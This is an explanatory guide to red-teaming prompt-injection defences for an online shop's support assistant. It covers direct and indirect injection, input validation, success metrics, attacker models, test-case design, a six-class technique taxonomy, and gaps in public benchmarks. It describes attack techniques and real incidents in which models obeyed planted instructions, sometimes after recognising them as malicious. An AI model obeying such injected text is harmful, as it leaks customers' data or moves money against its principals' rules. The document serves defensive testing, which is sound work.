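# Testing Prompt-Injection Defences: Attempting Bypass and Strengthening Input Validation

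## What prompt injection is and what input validation can check

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. A language model is a program that continues text, and software firms now use such models to build email assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents. Anyone who can add text to a model's input can try to steer its output. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, as it had in both earlier editions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that few incidents are on record. But *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, lists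 vendor-confirmed exploits that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click by the victim and ran code through GitHub Copilot. It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections on more than 12,000.

Developers try to keep injected instructions out with input validation, which here means any check or change applied to content before the model acts on it, from a length limit to a trained detector.

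The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation made OpenAI's GPT-3 print a taunt instead of the French. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. That same week Twitter users used the technique on a recruitment startup's bot, which answered any post about remote work, and got it to publish threats and its own hidden instructions. In all these cases the attacker typed the text. The first indirect attacks came in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, planted instructions on a web page that human visitors could not see. Microsoft's Bing Chat followed the instructions when a user opened the page beside the chat window.

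### One stream of text

A hypothetical customer-support assistant for an online shop can look up orders, send emails and issue refunds. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the application starts the model's input with the developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt, which tell the model to be polite, refund only under certain conditions and never disclose another customer's data. The application then adds the customer's message. The model outputs a request for an order lookup, and the application appends the result, including the courier's note. If the customer mentions an earlier email, the application appends that too. At every step, the model processes all of this text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments.

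The shop trusts the developer's instructions and, within limits, the customer's request. The courier's note and the email are untrusted content because nobody has confirmed that the developer or the authorised user wrote them. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary of how vendors rank these channels, the developer's prompt outranks the user's message, and tool results, retrieved documents, web pages and uploaded files have no authority. The model should use them as information and never follow instructions in them.

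Applications label the parts of the input with tags that mark where the user's turn or a tool's output begins. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. No separate mechanism stops a sentence in the courier's note from acting as a command. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured models' internal states and found that models identify the source of a passage more by its style than by its tag. A planted sentence that sounds like a user can therefore be treated as if the user wrote it.

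### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a customer types text meant to extract a shop's system prompt or a refund outside the rules, and the shop bears the loss. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on deployed AI systems, notes that the effects normally reach only the person typing, unless several users share one context. Its examples include attempts to make a company's chatbot make legally binding statements.

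In indirect injection, a third party writes the injected text into something the model will read later, such as an email, a product review or a web page. The user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines prompt injection as this case alone. In its example, a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails, and the agent sends the user's bank statements to one of the senders.

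Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe an attacker who gets a user to copy text from a website and paste it into a chat. The text arrives as user input, but a stranger wrote it to target the user. It makes sense for testers to treat pasted text as untrusted content, as the vendor rankings do with text quoted inside a user's message.

In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user tries to make the model produce content that its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon, and the harm falls on whoever that content might hurt. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. OWASP classes jailbreaks as direct injection, while Damianakis and Psounis hold that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap but neither contains the other, because an injection must override somebody's trusted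 instructions. Their definition is more useful for testing an application. Text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor breaks only the shop's rules, and a test suite made up of weapons questions would miss it.

The distinction also affects what counts as a good defence. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *PIPETTE*, a study of training models against injections, that a model facing a jailbreak only needs to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user's request is harmless, and refusing would leave it undone. The support assistant has to ignore the planted sentence and still use the rest of the email to find the parcel.

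### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. If a program inserts a visitor's entry, such as a username, directly into a SQL query, a visitor who enters the right punctuation followed by a command can read or delete the data. Programmers solved this with the parameterised query. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value whatever characters it contains, so the program doesn't have to recognise an attack to prevent it.

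In 2022 Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields and that injections in the data field still worked. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current models.

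The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a fuller argument in December 2025. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that parameterised queries work because databases already process instructions and data differently. A language model makes no such distinction, since it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Detectors, special training and markings around data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

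David C instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a component with more privileges than they have into using those privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do, and to keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

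The argument makes a convincing case that no arrangement of the prompt can give the same assurance as a parameterised query. But developers can only learn how often injections succeed against a particular system by measuring it, because the rate can differ enormously between two systems built on the same principle. Full separation of instructions from data is also still possible wherever the attacker's input does not have to be free text.

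### What each input control can decide

Type limits can keep written instructions out of fields that don't need free text. If an order-number field accepts only eight digits, no instruction in words can pass through it, and the check doesn't depend on knowing what attacks look like. The same is true of dates and amounts. But a type check only tests a value's form. OWASP gives the example of a malicious tool response that has a valid format but names the wrong person in its recipient field.

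Length limits help less, because the customer's message must remain free text and an injection can fit in one sentence. They do block one type of attack that OWASP lists, in which an extremely long input makes the developer's warnings lose their effect.

Allow-lists accept only what the developer has specified in advance. A closed list of values, such as the shop's product categories, is as strong as a type limit. An allow-list of characters is much weaker because, although it can remove invisible control characters, an attacker can write an injection with ordinary letters. An allow-list of sources confirms where a page came from but doesn't check its current content. In an example from OWASP, an attacker compromises the website that an assistant uses to answer questions about cars.

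Character normalisation rewrites text into a standard form so that later checks all work on the same thing. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has many ways to write what looks like one word, and OWASP sets out the repairs:

- Unicode normalisation (the form called NFKC) merges variant encodings of a character, and a separate pass strips zero-width and other invisible ones.
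- Case-folding removes differences between capitals and small letters. It must not depend on the computer's language setting, since a machine set to Turkish turns a capital I into a dotless ı and a rule looking for "ignore" then misses the word.
- A mapping of look-alikes catches, for example, a Cyrillic а standing in for a Latin a, which NFKC leaves untouched.

None of this says whether a message is hostile. Normalisation makes disguises fail, and a plainly worded injection has no disguise to lose.

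Pattern rules search for phrases or structures typical of attacks. They are fast, and anyone can see why a rule fired. However, the patterns they detect can be absent from an injection and present in a harmless message. David C warns specifically against relying on these rules, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. An attacker can also split the text over several messages, each harmless by itself. Support desks also face false positives, because customers' tickets are full of legitimate instructions (cancel the earlier request, use the new address). OWASP names support tickets as a case in which developers may have to tune their detection.

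Trained detectors classify text as injection or harmless using features learned from examples, so they can catch wordings that nobody wrote a rule for. Some are small classifiers, and others are full language models instructed to judge the input. OWASP recommends the language models for high-risk uses, though they add delay and expense and, if an outside service runs them, require sending customers' text to another company. A detector's result is an estimate, so it can miss injections and flag harmless text. Accuracy also varies between languages, so a shop with customers in five languages needs to measure the miss rate in each. A language model used as a detector is also open to injection itself. Willison's first post already included a planted sentence that caused the detector to reverse its finding. According to earlier studies that Ye and colleagues cite, attackers who adapt to a defence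 often reach success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

Delimiters mark untrusted text for the model, for instance by enclosing the email in tags or a structured field, along with an instruction to ignore any commands inside. David C counts this among the measures that make injection harder, and it takes little effort. However, delimiters don't reject any input, and whether they have any effect depends on the model. OWASP notes that most current models have no strict mechanism for ignoring a marked region. Goodside proposed the earliest version, wrapping the text in quoted fields, the day after he posted his first examples, and another user soon found an injection that worked despite the quotes. Delimiters also don't prevent direct injection, where the attacker writes in the place reserved for the user.

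OWASP advises running these checks as early as possible, for instance when the application fetches an email, because checking only the customer's message does not cover what the assistant reads afterwards.

Three further controls act after the model has processed the input. Output checks inspect the model's answer or proposed action before anything leaves the system. Tool permissions limit what the assistant can do, whatever it has read. Human approval requires a person to authorise selected actions, such as a large refund.

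### Four measures

Three of the standard measures follow *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents, meaning models that call tools. It combines 97 tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. The false positive rate comes from detector testing. Suppose the shop writes 40 attack scenarios, each pairing a customer's task with an attacker's goal, and attempts each one five times, for a total of 200 attempts.

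| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker's goal is achieved | 12 of 200 attempts succeed: 6% of attempts |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless inputs that a detector flags | The detector flags 30 of 1,000 ordinary messages: 3% |
| Benign utility | Share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack present | The assistant completes 90 of 100 tasks: 90% |
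| Utility under attack | Share of the user's tasks still completed with an injection present | The customer's task succeeds in 150 of the 200 attacked runs: 75% |

ASR can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. If the 12 successful attempts out of 200 fall in 8 of the 40 scenarios, the ASR is 6% of attempts and 20% of scenarios. The per-scenario figure is closer to the position of an attacker who can try five times and needs to succeed only once. Definitions of utility under attack also vary by author. Debenedetti and colleagues count an attacked run only if the user's task succeeds and the attack has no side effects, whereas He and colleagues count every attacked run in which the task succeeds. If the assistant finished the customer's task in 150 of 200 runs but leaked data in 10 of those 150, utility under attack is 70% by the first definition and 75% by the second.

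A low attack success rate (ASR) means little without the other figures, because a filter that blocks every message has an ASR of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that extends AgentDojo with generated attacks, gives a real example. A fixed set of injections succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding PIGuard, a trained detector, reduced that to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Few support desks would accept a 35-point loss of utility for a reduction of less than ten points in attack success.

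## Deciding what to test, against whom, and what counts as a failure

Before writing any injections, a tester has to decide which inputs an attacker could reach, which events count as a successful attack, and how well informed and persistent an attacker to assume. Two testers who make different choices can report very different attack success rates for the same assistant.

The online shop's support assistant reads text from five channels: customer messages, the bodies of emails, attachments, help pages retrieved from the shop's site, and notes on orders. It has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. The shop's rules allow it to look up only the orders of the customer in the conversation, and to email only the address on that customer's account. It may refund up to £50 by itself but must pass anything larger to staff for approval. All of these rules are in the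 system prompt, and the tools themselves carry out any well-formed request.

### Tracing inputs to actions

OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to begin by listing every external input, including retrieved documents and tool outputs. For each one, the tester needs to know who can put text there. The best place to check is the running system, because design documents tend to leave out later additions. For instance, suppliers can upload product instructions to the shop's help site, even though its pages look like the work of the shop's own staff.

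| Channel | Who can write in it | Trust | A path worth testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message | The customer, and strangers whose text the customer pastes | The customer's request is trusted within the shop's rules; pasted text is untrusted | A customer talks the assistant into an £80 refund |
| Email body | Anyone who knows the support address | Untrusted | An email gets an order history sent to a new address |
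| Attachment | Whoever made the file, who may not be the sender | Untrusted | Hidden text in a PDF receipt triggers a refund |
| Help page | Shop staff and suppliers | Trusted only where staff alone can edit | A supplier's page causes the assistant to email customers' details to the supplier |
| Order note | The customer at checkout, warehouse staff, the courier | Untrusted | A courier's note leads to a lookup of someone else's order |

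The customer's own message belongs in the inventory too, because a dishonest customer can use it for direct injection.

All five channels feed the same sequence of tokens, so text from any of them can influence any of the three tools, giving 15 combinations of channel and tool. The application can rule some of them out, for example by switching off the refund tool while the assistant answers a general question from the help pages. The tester should treat the rest as possible attack paths, even where the system prompt forbids them, because nothing enforces such a rule against an injection, as OWASP points out.

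The most damaging paths use two tools. If a courier's note gets the assistant to look up another customer's order and then email the result to a stranger, each tool has worked normally. Willison calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. SC Media describes a related design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. The support assistant does all three in a normal conversation. If the shop cannot remove any of them, it should first test the paths that run from an untrusted channel to an email or a refund.

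### Failures that someone can look up

"The model said something bad" is too vague to use as a failure condition. Two people reading the same transcript could disagree about it, and a program has nothing definite to check. The wording of a reply is also poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. An assistant might quote an injected sentence to warn the customer about it, and a keyword search would count that as a successful attack. A reply can also recognise an attack that succeeds. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran web pages containing real injections through 13 models. In six runs, the model identified the injection as malicious and followed it anyway.

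A failure condition should instead name an event that leaves a record:

| Failure | Event | Where the tester sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without approval | The payment system processes a refund above £50 with no matching staff approval | Payment and approval logs |
| Another customer's data disclosed | A reply or email contains personal or order details from an account other than the one in the conversation | Replies and captured emails |
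| Mail to an outside address | The assistant sends an email to any address except the one on the customer's account | Mail log |
| Canary value revealed | A fake secret from the system prompt or a staff-only note appears in text that leaves the system | Replies and captured emails |

For systems that take actions, OWASP considers checking the resulting changes more effective than scanning the model's output, and it recommends pairing each attack with its own check. Testers also need to write down the exceptions. A gift order can legitimately contain a second person's name and address, so the disclosure check must compare details with other accounts' records rather than flag every unfamiliar name. An exact search for a canary value would miss one that the assistant spelled out letter by letter or split across two replies.

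Sometimes the failure is the reply itself. OWASP gives the example of a user who persuades a car dealership's chatbot to quote a price, which the dealer might then have to honour. The shop can still define this kind of failure as a specific event, such as a reply that promises a discount missing from its price list. For offensive language there is often no record to check against, so a person or a language model has to judge the reply against written criteria.

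Testers must also decide in advance how to count an attack that partly succeeds. Suppose an injected email makes the assistant request a refund on an order the shop has already refunded, and the payment system rejects the duplicate. The attacker received no money, so the attempt does not count towards the ASR. But the injection passed the input checks and the model followed it, so the tester should record the attempted call as well as the outcome. OWASP also lets a system pass when an attack succeeds but triggers an alert, provided that the response limits the harm enough. That could apply to a refund the shop can cancel within hours, but hardly to an email containing someone's home address.

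Not all failures matter equally. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, ranks injections by what the attacker wants, because its researchers have a limited view of which techniques succeed. Nonsense output is low severity, unauthorised transactions are high, and leaks of sensitive information or of the system prompt are critical. A shop knows its own system, so it can rank failures more exactly, by the harm each would do. For example, if the system prompt contains only rules about politeness and refunds, leaking it does less harm than leaking one customer's address.

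### How capable an attacker to assume

An attacker model specifies what the attacker knows about the defence, which channels they can write in, what they see after each attempt, and how many attempts they get. The shop has at least two realistic attackers. A dishonest customer types into the chat, reads each reply and can rephrase immediately, until the shop suspends the account. A stranger who emails the support address hoping to get other customers' data sees nothing unless the assistant replies.

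The stranger can also open an account with the shop, send emails and attachments to their own conversation, and watch how the assistant responds before attacking anybody else. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that job applicants know employers use automated screening but cannot observe or query the system. That assumption is reasonable for a recruiter's internal software, but it would understate what an attacker can find out about a public support assistant.

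*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker for testing agents and specifies each of these points. The attacker can plant text in content that the agent reads, and it has access to the user's request. After each attempt, it receives the outcome and the agent's tool calls and visible replies. It has no access to the system prompt or information about which defences are in place, and it has a limited number of attempts per scenario.

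The reason to go further and assume that the attacker knows the defence is that defences are hard to keep secret. If the shop uses a published detector, an attacker can download it and try out wordings in private, where failed attempts have no consequences. System prompts can leak, sometimes through prompt injection itself. OWASP tells testers to always assume that attackers know the attacks in the test set, and to treat an attack as likely wherever the attacker can write to the input directly. Assuming too much knowledge is also a less serious mistake than assuming too little. The shop may spend money on a gap that few people could have found, whereas the opposite mistake may leave it believing that the gap does not exist.

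Such well-informed attackers may be rare, however. Damianakis and Psounis concede this even of their own, less informed attacker. Real attackers seldom know the deployment, and each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to catch them, so the measured success rates do not estimate real-world risk. They chose a permissive model because it exposes the weaknesses that remain once a system resists most fixed injections. This makes it useful for finding and repairing gaps, but a poor basis for forecasting the shop's losses or deciding whether to spend money on the assistant or on preventing card fraud.

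A failed attempt endangers an attacker only if it raises an alert and someone acts on it, so how much the risk of detection deters attackers depends on the shop. If the shop suspends accounts after ten flagged messages, ten is a defensible attempt budget for a customer with one account, but not for someone who can open 20. The tester has to fix the budget before the run, because the ASR tends to rise with the number of attempts.

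The shop would do well to test its defences against two kinds of attacker and report the results separately. One is an outsider who sees only what a customer can see, and the other has read the system prompt and can query the detector.

### What attackers have done so far

Most of the measured evidence suggests that attackers are still unsophisticated. In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, which turned up mostly articles about the subject. They had the Gemini model classify the intent of each match, then reviewed the results by hand. The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, and traps for crawlers, one of which led to a page that never finished loading. Few aimed at data theft,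 and the researchers saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that others had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without an absolute count their rate is unknown.

Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in part of the same archive's October 2025 snapshot, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 81% of them themselves. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which only 13 were meant to extract data and 157 to make a system run commands, such as deleting a database. Both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal systems. The team then tested a sample of 100 injections on the 13 models. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the injection in 3.9% of runs, and the small models did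 so in 8%.

Security firms have found more deliberate attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes a web page, found by Forcepoint, that contained a fully specified PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in various ways, to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 describes indirect injection as "actively weaponized" but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker. Both firms sell security products, and the attempts they found are not evidence that anyone was harmed.

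All of this concerns the open web, and the support assistant reads almost none of the open web. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that agents for tasks such as customer support often work on such pages.

Prompt injection may be more common in attachments than on web pages. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of the injected texts contained no explicit instruction, only material such as invisible lists of skills, which is closer to keyword stuffing than to prompt injection. The rest amount to at most about one résumé in a thousand, which could still be a hundred times the rate for web pages. Applicants stand to gain if the software misreads their documents, as do customers who attach receipts to refund claims. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has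 Known For 25 Years*, reports white text on a white background in a US court filing.

Scholten and Filar (2026) write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the email injections their firm sees try to make AI security tools pass a malicious message as harmless. The firm, Sublime Security, sells email protection, so it may see more of these than other companies do. Even so, the shop should expect some injections to target its detector rather than the assistant.

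These findings give the shop a minimum standard. An assistant that obeys the crude injections already in circulation needs repair, even if it passes every other test. The findings don't show how much further an attacker with money to gain might go. The shop can get better evidence about its own channels by searching several months of stored emails, attachments and order notes for injections, if its privacy rules allow it.

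### The test environment

Testing on the live assistant would risk real money and real customers' data, so the tester works on a copy. OWASP advises giving it the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. Attacks should go through the application's interface, not straight to the model, so that they are subject to the same filters as in production. Indirect injections should also arrive by their real route. For example, a test PDF should go through the upload form and the program that extracts its text. The form in which the model receives the content can change the result. In the experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, the models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs on plain text but in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML or a structured snapshot of it, probably because the structure showed that the injected passage was hidden.

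The copy contains no real customers. The shop creates at least two fake accounts, because a test for leaks between customers needs a second customer. Each account has its own name, address and orders, so any leaked detail identifies its source. For the same reason, the tester puts a different random string, called a canary value, in each of three places: the system prompt, a staff-only note and the second customer's record.

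The tester blocks all outside connections except the one to the model provider. A substitute mail server accepts and stores every message without delivering it, and a substitute payment system accepts and records every refund without paying it. Both should return the same responses as the real services, because an assistant that receives an error may retry or change course. The tester should also log whatever the firewall blocks, because if the assistant tries to load an image from an outside address with a customer's details in the link, the live system might have leaked those details.

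The tester needs written permission from the shop and should check that the model provider's terms allow the test. A scoping list in an article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, covers the test accounts, the operating environment, the data testers may access, prohibited actions, stop conditions and a procedure for urgent findings. For the shop, a sensible stop condition would be finding a real customer's data in the copy. A flaw that attackers could already exploit in the live assistant would be an urgent finding.

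Before the first attack, the tester runs ordinary traffic through the copy. OWASP explains that without this baseline, nobody can tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. A request for a £20 refund should go through, a request for £80 should wait for approval, and a confirmation email should arrive at the address on the account. If an innocent request for £80 goes through without approval, the approval rule is already broken, and a later attack that gets the same refund would not show that injection was the cause. Running 100 ordinary tasks and 1,000 ordinary messages at this stage also measures benign utility and the false positive rate.

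The tester also checks the success checks by causing each failure on purpose, for example by putting a canary value into an outgoing email by hand, and confirming that the check records it. OWASP also recommends sending requests directly to the tools, without the model. In the shop's case, this would show, before anyone had written an injection, that an unapproved £80 refund would go through, because the approval rule exists only in the system prompt.

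## Building the test cases

A test case for the support assistant combines a channel, an attacker's goal, a technique for constructing the injected text, and a task from the customer. In one case, an attacker puts a forged tool result (technique) in an order note (channel) to obtain another customer's address (goal) while the customer in the chat asks about a parcel (task). The goals come from the shop's four failure conditions, so each already has a success check.

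The tester should be able to change one part and keep the other three. Suppose every order-note case used a forged tool result and every email case used a false claim of authority. If only the order notes succeeded, the shop could not tell whether its weak point was the channel or the technique. Single changes to one starting case separate the two:

| Case | Channel | Goal | Technique | User task |
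|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Order note | Another customer's data | Forged tool result | Find a parcel |
| New channel | Email body | Another customer's data | Forged tool result | Find a parcel |
| New goal | Order note | Refund above £50 | Forged tool result | Find a parcel |
| New technique | Order note | Another customer's data | Claim of authority | Find a parcel |
| New user task | Order note | Another customer's data | Forged tool result | Email a delivery summary |

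Any of these changes can alter the result. Khodayari and colleagues showed the effect of the channel in an experiment where models obeyed fewer injections when they received a page's HTML. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment on technique, in which recasting a single data leak raised its success rate against GPT-4o from 0% to as much as 100%. The user's task matters because an injected instruction to send an email stands out less when the user has just asked the model to send one.

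Testers often name cases by goal alone, such as "the refund injection", and many published lists of attacks similarly mix goals and delivery routes with ways of building the text. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier classification schemes and found that 709 of the 1,488 categories described something other than how the text was built, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route.

### Six classes of technique

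PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, classifies injections only by how they are constructed. It takes the attacker's request as fixed, say an email to an outside address, and covers what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. Damianakis and Psounis describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on a different feature of the text and gives one class of injection.

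| The model's decision | Class | Examples of techniques | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | Obfuscation | Encoding, switching language, splitting the text into fragments | 8 | 29 |
| Attribute it to a source | Structural spoofing | Fake role tags, invented conversation turns, forged tool results | 5 | 14 |
| Recognise an instruction and rank it against others | Instruction manipulation | A plain command, an override, an extra step in the user's task | 7 | 26 |
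| Weigh the reasons to comply | Social engineering | Authority, urgency, a pretext | 7 | 32 |
| Judge the request within a situation | Scenario framing | A persona, a simulation, a fiction, a game | 4 | 13 |
| Choose the form of the response | Output coercion | A forced format, a ban on refusing | 3 | 18 |

The taxonomy snapshot behind AutoPI, the automated attacker from the same two researchers, has 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, compared with 131 sub-techniques in the published taxonomy. The extra one covers meaningless character sequences, a technique that previously had no sub-techniques.

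The attack classes exploit different properties of models. Obfuscation works because a model can read encoded or translated text that a detector may not recognise. Structural spoofing exploits training that makes models rely on the format of a conversation. Output coercion exploits their tendency to continue a response once it has started in a certain way. Because the countermeasures also differ, a test suite full of encoded messages would mostly test the shop's normaliser.

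Some cases are hard to label. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is social engineering, but the same claim inside a fake system tag is structural spoofing. Hiding an instruction in an HTML comment is a delivery method, so the tester should record it with the channel. Invisible Unicode characters that reach the model count as obfuscation.

Real injections usually combine techniques. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and found that the median template contained three techniques from two classes. They also examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents, none of which needed more than three classes. Many of those incidents depended on how the instruction was delivered, such as in a hidden comment, and the instruction was plainly worded. A tester who works only on clever wording and enters every injection in the chat box would miss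 attacks like these.

The six decisions are a simplified description of behaviour and do not correspond to identified stages inside a model. Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic and say they would add a class if an attack worked through some other feature of the text. None of the 1,488 earlier categories required a new class. Their labels closely matched the first author's own on 300 records, so they look reliable enough for planning tests, although nobody else checked them.

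### From 680 cases to 280

For the shop, testing every combination of five channels, four goals and 34 techniques takes 5 × 4 × 34 = 680 cases. Models can respond differently to the same input, so the tester runs each case five times, for a total of 3,400 runs.

This count assumes one user task for each combination of channel and goal. Three tasks would raise it to 10,200 runs. Using all 132 sub-techniques instead of the 34 techniques, still with one task, would raise it to 13,200. Testing sub-techniques in pairs would take even more runs, because the 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs, each of which would be tested with every combination of channel and goal.

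Human labour may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Somebody has to write or check 680 injections, investigate the successes, and repeat the work whenever the assistant changes. Damianakis and Psounis's system made about 100 attempts a minute against one commercial model, and at that rate 3,400 runs would take about 34 minutes.

A simple way to save work would be to drop the techniques that seem exotic, but this could remove a whole class. It's better to cut according to risk, starting with the 20 paths formed by five channels and four goals:

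| Risk of path | Paths | Techniques per path | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | All 34 | 136 |
| Medium | 8 | Two from each class | 96 |
| Low | 8 | One from each class | 48 |
| Total | 20 | | 280 |

Five repeats now take 1,400 runs, 59% fewer than before. The high-risk paths might lead from an email or an order note to another customer's data, from an email to an outside address, and from an attachment to a refund. The low-risk group could include the path from a help page that only staff can edit to a canary value in a system prompt that contains nothing sensitive.

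Every path still receives all six classes. The tester should rotate the techniques so that different low-risk paths get different techniques from each class. The largest class has eight techniques and there are eight low-risk paths, so even the low-risk paths can together cover all 34 techniques. The tester can use some of the effort saved to test combinations, starting with pairs that attackers already favour, such as a forged source with a claim of authority.

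The user task must make the assistant read the source that contains the injection. If the injection is in a help page but the customer only asks for an order number, the assistant won't read it, and the defence will appear to have worked. Testers should therefore use the run log to confirm that the injected text reached the model or that an input check stopped it first.

### What public test beds hold

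Researchers have published many sets of injections that a team can reuse to save time. AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, remains the standard in the research literature. AutoPI used a later version with 949 pairs of user task and attacker's goal, 560 of them in the workplace suite. A program checks each result by inspecting the state of the simulated environment, for example to see whether money has moved.

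However, most of AgentDojo's variety is in its tasks and goals. A typical run inserts each goal into one standard template, which presents the injection as an important message from the user. An assistant could learn to resist that template, pass hundreds of cases, and still be vulnerable to other techniques.

Agent Security Bench (ASB) has a similar problem on a larger scale. PIAtlas includes 2,000 ASB templates, but they repeat the same 400 tool names in a few different wrappers. All 2,000 use instruction manipulation, 40% also use structural spoofing, and none uses any of the other four classes.

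Damianakis and Psounis found the same narrowness in other benchmarks for agents. The table gives the percentage of labelled templates that contain each class:

| Source | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
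| ASB | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LLMail-Inject | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

Each of the four agent benchmarks covers two to four of the six classes, counting a class only if it appears in at least 5% of templates. LLMail-Inject instead comes from a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences. They used obfuscation far more than the benchmark writers did. Most entries failed, so the percentages show what people tried against a defence, not what worked. A support assistant that reads emails is still likely to face those attempts, and AgentDojo would barely test it against them.

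*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) raises the further objection that the attacks in AgentDojo and ASB are older than the defences under test. For example, a system called Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls, cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Those results show that Progent resists known attacks, but not how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

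*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a study listed by the German security research centre CISPA, covered 37 real applications, 185 injected tasks and 21 attack instructions in 143,745 queries. The real applications were more vulnerable than those common in research, and complex attack instructions worked less well than simple ones. The second finding is a good reason to keep the plain command in every test suite, even if it looks too obvious to work.

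The number of queries equals 37 × 185 × 21, so the researchers apparently ran each combination once. One run each is enough to compare averages across thousands of combinations, but it can easily miss a flaw that appears one time in five. A shop deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know about that flaw.

IPI Arena, another public set, has 41 scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use, and AI companies use versions of it in their reports. Some scenarios also require the agent to hide the attack from the user. Adding this requirement to the shop's cases would be useful, because a customer who sees an odd reply may report it.

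None of these sets contains the shop's refund rule or its courier notes, but the shop can use them to compare models before choosing one and to find techniques to rewrite for its own channels. The list also needs updating as new attacks appear. Google, for example, catalogues new injection attacks on its Workspace office software through internal and external programmes that include human testers.

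### Technique coverage

The ASR shows how often attacks succeed, and technique coverage shows how many kinds of attack succeed. Damianakis and Psounis define coverage as the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques with at least one successful injection. The shop also needs to report the share it tried. If the tester tried all 34 techniques and nine succeeded, coverage is 34 of 34 by attempts and 9 of 34 by successes. The first figure shows how thorough the test was, and the second shows how widely the assistant is exposed.

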